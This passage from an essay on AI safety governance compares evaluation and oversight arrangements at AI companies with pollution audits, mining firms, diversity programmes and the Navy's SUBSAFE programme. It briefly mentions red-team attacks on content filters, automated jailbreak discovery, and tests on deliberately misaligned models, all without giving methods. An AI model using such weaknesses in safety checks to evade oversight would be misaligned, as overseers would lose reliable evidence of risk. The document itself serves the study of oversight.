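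No law makes AI companies pay for one another's disasters, but they share a reputation, since a catastrophe at one company could bring strict rules for all of them. This tie is weaker than shared liability because, as King and Lenox point out, a trade association can protect a shared reputation by changing public opinion without reducing the danger. If AI companies had to contribute to the damages from a rival's accident, they would have more reason to report a rival they thought careless. But they might also have less reason to be careful themselves, since others would share the cost.

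Peer inspection would be harder for AI companies to copy. Nuclear utilities mostly served different regions, so they had little to lose by showing one another how they ran a reactor. An AI company that let a rival's engineers inspect its training methods could lose its lead. A permanent inspectorate with its own staff would reduce this problem, provided the staff did not soon leave for a competitor.

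### Measuring smoke and measuring catastrophe

The hardest part of Gujarat's reform to apply to AI is the repeat reading. Two competent teams can put instruments in the same chimney and get similar results, so a large difference suggests that one of them made a mistake or lied. No instrument measures the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, so if one evaluator puts it at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 50, nobody can tell which is closer to the truth.

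Paying evaluators for accuracy wouldn't work for an overall judgement of risk. A company or government could pay evaluators for agreeing with a second team, but that would reward them for guessing what other experts will say. An evaluator who noticed a danger that everyone else had missed would earn less for reporting it.

Evaluators can check narrower claims the way Gujarat's colleges did. A second team could repeat an attack on a company's filters, or test whether the company's weapons test catches models that experts have deliberately made dangerous. It should probably repeat every important test rather than a fifth of them. If each visit or review had a 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who invented readings on ten visits would have about an 89% chance of at least one re-check (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but an AI evaluator who wrote three careless reviews would have only about a 49% chance (1 −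 0.8³).

A regulator with results from many companies could also look for a cluster of results just below a limit, the pattern that exposed Gujarat's auditors. One such result, like Anthropic's estimate that AI had sped up its research by slightly less than a factor of two, shows nothing by itself, but dozens across several companies would be suspicious.

These checks would be worth having even though they cover only part of the risk. If a company knew it would face a real penalty when a second team's attack got past its filters, it would probably maintain them better and be less likely to leave a gap open for eleven months. But the regulator in Gujarat already knew which pollutants to measure, while AI evaluators also have to look for dangers that nobody has listed. A second team that repeated the first team's tests would miss the same dangers.

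## Which arrangements inside a company keep work tied to the risk

Staff who work with a model every day may notice a danger that no outside tester thought to look for. Whether anyone acts on it depends partly on how the company organises its safety work. Most of the evidence about which arrangements help comes from outside AI, including mining companies, diversity programmes and submarines.

### Wijen's three remedies

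Strict, uniform rules can secure compliance at the expense of the goal, and Wijen proposed three ways to reduce that trade-off.

One arrangement is to consider how a rule would affect the whole system before writing it. Rule-makers can map the people and activities the rule would affect, use simulations or scenarios to compare it with the alternatives, and drop it if its side effects would defeat its purpose. For example, expensive inspections can exclude the poor farmers a standard is supposed to help. Before adding another compulsory test, an AI company could ask what its testers would stop doing to make time for it.

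Another remedy is to get people to adopt the goal as their own. Standard-setters can screen applicants, train them regularly in the purpose of the rules and have them compare experiences, as several do through farmers' clubs. People who care about the goal need fewer rules, and standard-setters can give them more freedom to try new methods. Wijen thinks it would be naive to expect this to convert people who joined only for the money. AI companies have an advantage because many of their safety staff took the job out of concern about AI. But someone still needs to check the results, since the charity workers who ended up counting toilets presumably cared about health.

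Wijen also recommends combining a few core rules for everyone with variants for different circumstances. Under a fishing standard, small fisheries in poor countries, which have little data, could submit different evidence than large cooperatives do. Starbucks and the charity Conservation International based a coffee standard on field experiments in the countries where farmers would use it. In AI, the variants would probably depend on the type of danger and the generation of model. A core rule could require evidence that every safety test can catch a dangerous model, while the biology and hacking teams choose their own tests and replace them when they go out of date.

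Wijen illustrated these remedies with examples but did not test them.

### Thirteen projects at four companies

The best direct test is *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*, by Andromachi Athanasopoulou and colleagues. They compared four multinationals, which they call SouthMining, NorthMining, WaterCo and TobaCo, using 81 interviews and 70 reports, news articles and web pages. They identified 13 social or environmental projects that the companies had clearly carried out, and asked whether each had achieved its purpose.

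To judge this, the researchers compared the views of managers with those of the people each project was meant to help. The two groups disagreed about three projects, and in those cases the researchers sided with the people meant to benefit, because managers tend to be optimistic about their own work. By this measure, five of the seven projects at SouthMining and WaterCo succeeded, compared with one of the six at NorthMining and TobaCo.

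NorthMining's worst failure involved a partnership with local authorities in a developing country, meant to benefit people living near a mine. The company obeyed the law and paid its taxes, but the authorities were corrupt and most of the money left the region. Residents occupied the mine, the government sent troops, and many people died. The company's head of legal affairs admitted that it "ought to have been a bit cleverer" about local conditions.

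At SouthMining and WaterCo, local managers changed the company's practices in response to what they learned locally. SouthMining, for example, consulted local people about its HIV programme. Within three years, roughly 86% of its HIV-positive employees had registered, and nearly half of those had started treatment. At NorthMining and TobaCo, senior managers collected information centrally and tried to make practices consistent across the company. Athanasopoulou and colleagues call the first approach experimental and the second consistency-oriented.

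Twelve of the 45 people interviewed at SouthMining and WaterCo said, without being asked, that social responsibility increased profits. None of the 36 people interviewed at the other two companies said this, though 17 said it reduced risks to the business. The researchers think that managers who take the eventual profit for granted are freer to ask whether a project works, because they don't have to keep proving that it pays.

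With only thirteen projects, chance could explain the pattern. If the six successes had fallen at random, SouthMining and WaterCo would have had at least five of them about 8% of the time. The gap is also smaller if success is judged by the managers' views alone, rather than by siding with beneficiaries. On that measure, six of seven projects succeeded at those two companies and three of six at the others. Some of the evidence about beneficiaries' views came from campaign groups or managers rather than from the beneficiaries themselves. The goals also differed in difficulty. TobaCo was trying to end child labour in tobacco farming, which is probably harder than running a popular community programme.

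The study implies that an AI company that keeps improving its tests could do worse in an audit than one that keeps running an obsolete test. An inspector can easily see whether a company does the same thing everywhere, but usually lacks the local knowledge to tell whether a change of method was a good one. According to the update log for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one of the four lapses the company reported in 2024 was replacing placeholder tasks, a change Anthropic believed had made the assessment stronger.

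A company could also use experimentation as an excuse to drop safeguards it finds inconvenient. Athanasopoulou and colleagues suggest that outsiders ask who gathered the information in a company's report, who has the authority to change a practice, and what it learned from its failures. An evaluator would probably have to interview staff to get reliable answers.

### Making somebody responsible

Research on workplace diversity has a clearer measure of success, because employers can count how many managers are women or black. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) studied 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002, combining their annual reports to the government with a survey of when each had adopted any of seven common diversity programmes.

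Some employers made somebody responsible for progress by appointing a diversity manager, setting up a committee, or writing an affirmative action plan with yearly goals and a person in charge of them. These programmes were followed by the broadest increases in diversity among managers. Networking and mentoring programmes were followed by modest changes. Training managers about bias, or assessing them on diversity in performance reviews, was not followed by an increase.

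Training and the other weak programmes worked better in workplaces that had also made somebody responsible. Kalev and colleagues argue that production targets tend to take priority over a goal when everyone shares responsibility for it but nobody has it as their main job.

Twelve years later, *Why Doesn't Diversity Training Work?* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2018) concluded that hundreds of studies going back to the 1930s suggest that anti-bias training does not change the workplace. By 2005, 65% of large firms were offering diversity training anyway. Kalev told the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007) that people mistakenly think the solution is "just to reverse the cause". If biased managers cause inequality, for example, training them seems the obvious solution. An AI company whose staff underestimate a danger could make the same mistake by sending them on a course.

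The 2006 study did not assign programmes at random, though following the same workplaces for years helps. An employer may appoint a diversity manager when its leaders start to care about diversity, and their interest could have caused the increase. The government data also put nearly all managers in one category, so they can't show whether women and black employees reached senior posts.

Karnofsky expects performance reviews to help push Anthropic's staff towards its published safety goals, but in these workplaces reviews did little unless somebody was also responsible for the outcome. Holding a safety officer responsible for preventing a catastrophe is also harder than holding a diversity manager responsible for a number that the employer reports every year. An AI company could instead hold the officer responsible for something it can check, such as whether its tests catch models that experts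 have made dangerous.

### The submarine safety programme

The investigators of the *Columbia* accident admired the US Navy's submarine programme, which the Navy had reformed after losing the submarine *Thresher*. It sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to a congressional committee, describes what the Navy believed had happened and how it had responded.

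The submarine *Thresher* had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent were below standard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 might have been, but the submarine still went to sea. The Navy doesn't know exactly why it sank, but believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room.

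Within two months the Navy had created a safety programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only keeping water out of a submarine and getting the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The Navy set up a separate project to develop a way to rescue crews from disabled submarines, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command.

Certifying a submarine involves three independent parts of the organisation. A programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, presents the evidence. A technical authority sets the requirements and decides on any exceptions, and a safety office audits the work. Any of the three can stop the certification until a problem is resolved.

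The Navy also requires what it calls objective quality evidence. Workers sign records of each weld, inspection and test. The Navy will not certify the submarine without those records, however good the work was. Auditors also inspect a sample of the installed equipment and watch work in progress, which helps keep the system from becoming a paperwork exercise.

Staff must attend training every year, where they watch a video about the *Thresher* and listen to two minutes of audio of a submarine's hull collapsing. The diversity research casts doubt on whether training alone would do much, but the Navy combines it with clear responsibility. In the 708 workplaces, clear responsibility made training more effective.

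The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls the Navy's SUBSAFE programme "wildly successful". Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. By 2003 it had lost only one more, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. The Naval Sea Systems Command, which runs the programme, says no certified submarine has ever been lost.

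Such a large fall is very unlikely to be luck, but SUBSAFE may not explain all of it. The earlier average includes decades of older submarines, and better designs might have reduced losses without the programme. If better designs alone had cut the rate to one loss every 20 years (an invented figure), there would still be about a 13% chance of 40 years without a loss (0.95⁴⁰). There was no comparison group, and most of these facts come from the Navy. Independent researchers have studied records of the *Thresher* that a lawsuit forced the Navy to release from 2020. Writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, they also concluded that SUBSAFE could have prevented the submarine's loss.

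SUBSAFE itself drifted, despite the signatures, the audits and the memory of 129 deaths. By the mid-1980s audits had found discrepancies and several SUBSAFE components had failed, so the Navy asked a group of senior experts to investigate. According to Sullivan, they found complacency "fostered by past success", and staff were beginning to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy noticed before it lost a certified submarine, partly because it had taken smaller failures seriously and ordered a full evaluation in 1984. Even a well-designed safety programme seems to need an occasional outside check on whether people still believe in it.

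Strict, uniform requirements worked well for the Navy, but consistency seems to have worked badly for NorthMining and TobaCo. This is probably because engineers understand how flooding sinks a submarine, so they know how a rule about pipe joints serves the goal. Athanasopoulou and colleagues also accept that consistent safety measures can reduce pollution accidents. The Navy made 37 changes to its rules in the first 11 years, but it expected everyone to follow them between revisions.

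AI companies could use both approaches. A filter that blocks advice on biological weapons suits strict rules. Staff could list every route by which a user can reach the model, and a separate office could refuse to approve a release without evidence that the filter works on each one. This check might have caught the gap in Anthropic's filters much sooner than the eleven months it took. Nobody understands hidden misalignment well enough to write such a list, so researchers working on it need more freedom to change their methods.

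### What AI companies already have

The table matches each arrangement to the problem it addresses. Many of the examples are from Anthropic because it has published the most detail.

| Arrangement | Problem it addresses | Closest equivalent at an AI company | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying results and changing methods | Staff faithfully run a test that misses the danger | Anthropic's trials of its alignment tests on deliberately misaligned models | Results are harder to compare over time |
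| A person responsible for the outcome | Nobody carries out the policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Other staff may leave safety to that person |
| A technical authority separate from the schedule | Launch pressure, and warnings that come to seem normal | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which leaders can overrule | Delays, and fewer experts for other work |
| Public goals with dates | Teams put off work that no launch depends on | Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap | Work outside the list may suffer |
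| Near-miss reporting | There are too few disasters to learn from | Anthropic's internal incident alerts | Time spent on false alarms |
| Protected channels for staff | People fear the consequences of objecting | Anonymous reports at Anthropic | Investigators' time |
| Guaranteed staff or computing power | Safety teams lose budget disputes | OpenAI's 20% pledge to a team it later closed | Waste, if the team has no good use for the resources |

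Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, approves releases, receives reports of breaches and monitors whether the work has enough resources. Giving one person all these jobs makes it clear who should answer for a failure. But the Navy deliberately separates some of them, so that the manager who wants a submarine certified can't also relax the requirements. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy, which is a partial safeguard. The diversity study supports having such an officer, but the best evidence that Anthropic's officer changes decisions would be a list of releases the officer had delayed or refused.

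### Roadmaps and their grades

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) describes its public goals as a "forcing function" to get many departments to work together. Some older evidence indicates that goals can do this even when they are unrealistic. Kalev and colleagues cite a study of 3,091 American government contractors in which hiring goals had positive effects, although they were "wildly optimistic" and almost no employer met them. This suggests that a goal may not have to be as achievable as Karnofsky believes.

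In May 2026 Anthropic postponed part of a project on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September. It moved the staff to another roadmap goal, a long list of ordinary security improvements due by July 2027, because it thought this would make the company safer sooner. The move addressed Karnofsky's worry about the neglect of small, dull fixes. It is the clearest sign in the updates that a goal affected how staff spent their time, though Anthropic might have made the same choice without a public roadmap.

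The grades are harder to interpret. In October Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the postponed project, but it had not focused on physical security controls, which the original goal included. For its goal of finding jailbreaks automatically, the company compared its system with the best human entry on eight questions and three generations of biological weapons filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and drew the other. The result is strong, but it leaves out chemical weapons and the participants' combined efforts, both part of the goal archived in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

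Anthropic retired another goal, which concerned keeping Claude's training in line with its published document on how the model should behave. Staff had checked a sample of the training data for conflicts with the document, but stopped doing so routinely because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Stopping may have been sensible, but a weak check would also have found nothing new. Anthropic could test this by planting conflicting examples in the data and seeing whether the check catches them.

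The company also admitted that it had challenged its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. This is mildly encouraging, because a roadmap that never recorded a shortfall would be less believable. Still, a critic writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* saw nothing in the plan that seemed likely to bind the company in an important way. Goals with dates also favour work that staff can finish and describe, so a roadmap could reproduce the problem in the multitask model if managers paid attention only to the work it listed.

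### Near misses and protected channels

Near misses give a company something to study before a disaster, and they helped expose SUBSAFE's complacency in the 1980s. In AI, finding one overlooked cybersecurity incident led Anthropic to search hundreds of millions more transcripts. These single cases are some evidence that incidents change what a company does. A company that rewards teams for having few near misses could easily lose this information, because the simplest way to lower the count is to stop reporting them.

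Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three ways for staff to raise a concern: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful use, a forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.0 of the policy, staff can choose who receives a report of a breach, and the options include an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A report about the officer must go to at least one board member. The board gets a quarterly update on reports, including those that proved unfounded. Anthropic also promises that people who make reports will be protected from retaliation and that it will not use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

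In early 2026 the company added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This could help a junior employee who is unsure and doesn't want to accuse anyone. AIWI, which works on whistleblowing in AI, noted that an earlier version of the policy covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, not other misconduct.

Because the anonymous channel only takes reports of breaches, it can miss means-ends decoupling, where staff follow a policy that doesn't achieve its goal. A tester can use the channel to report colleagues for skipping a test, but not to report that the test itself seems useless. The tester could raise that in the suggestions forum, but the forum may not offer the same anonymity or reach the board. A company could easily fix this by letting staff use the anonymous channel to question whether a safeguard works, and by requiring somebody outside the team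 to reply.

Managers can also believe a reporting channel works when it is failing the people it is meant to help. SouthMining, one of the two more successful companies in the study of multinationals, set up a whistleblowing scheme to make its mines safer. Managers thought it had worked, but the evidence from the people it was meant to help was negative. Anthropic could publish how many reports it received each year and how many led to a change, without identifying anyone. A low number of reports could mean that staff had few concerns or that they were afraid to raise them.

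### Guaranteed resources

Anthropic's policy has the Responsible Scaling Officer oversee whether resources are sufficient, but it doesn't set the minimum staffing or investment that Williams and Freund suggested, so an outsider can't tell when resources fall short. OpenAI's pledge to Superalignment was vague. A company could make a clearer pledge by committing a specific share of the chips in use each quarter to safety work, letting the safety team decide how to use them, and having someone outside the company confirm the amount.

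The evidence for such guarantees is weak, because the best-known one failed and nobody has compared companies that have them with companies that don't. The Navy's experience suggests that staffing matters even in a well-designed programme. From 1998 its submarine engineers' organisation hired more than 1,000 engineers but had a net gain of only about 300. Sullivan still worried that it would soon have too few to oversee construction and maintenance properly.

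A guaranteed budget protects a team from losing funding disputes, but it doesn't ensure that the team chooses the right work. The company could reserve part of that budget for trying to show that its existing tests fail, and give that work to people who did not design the tests.
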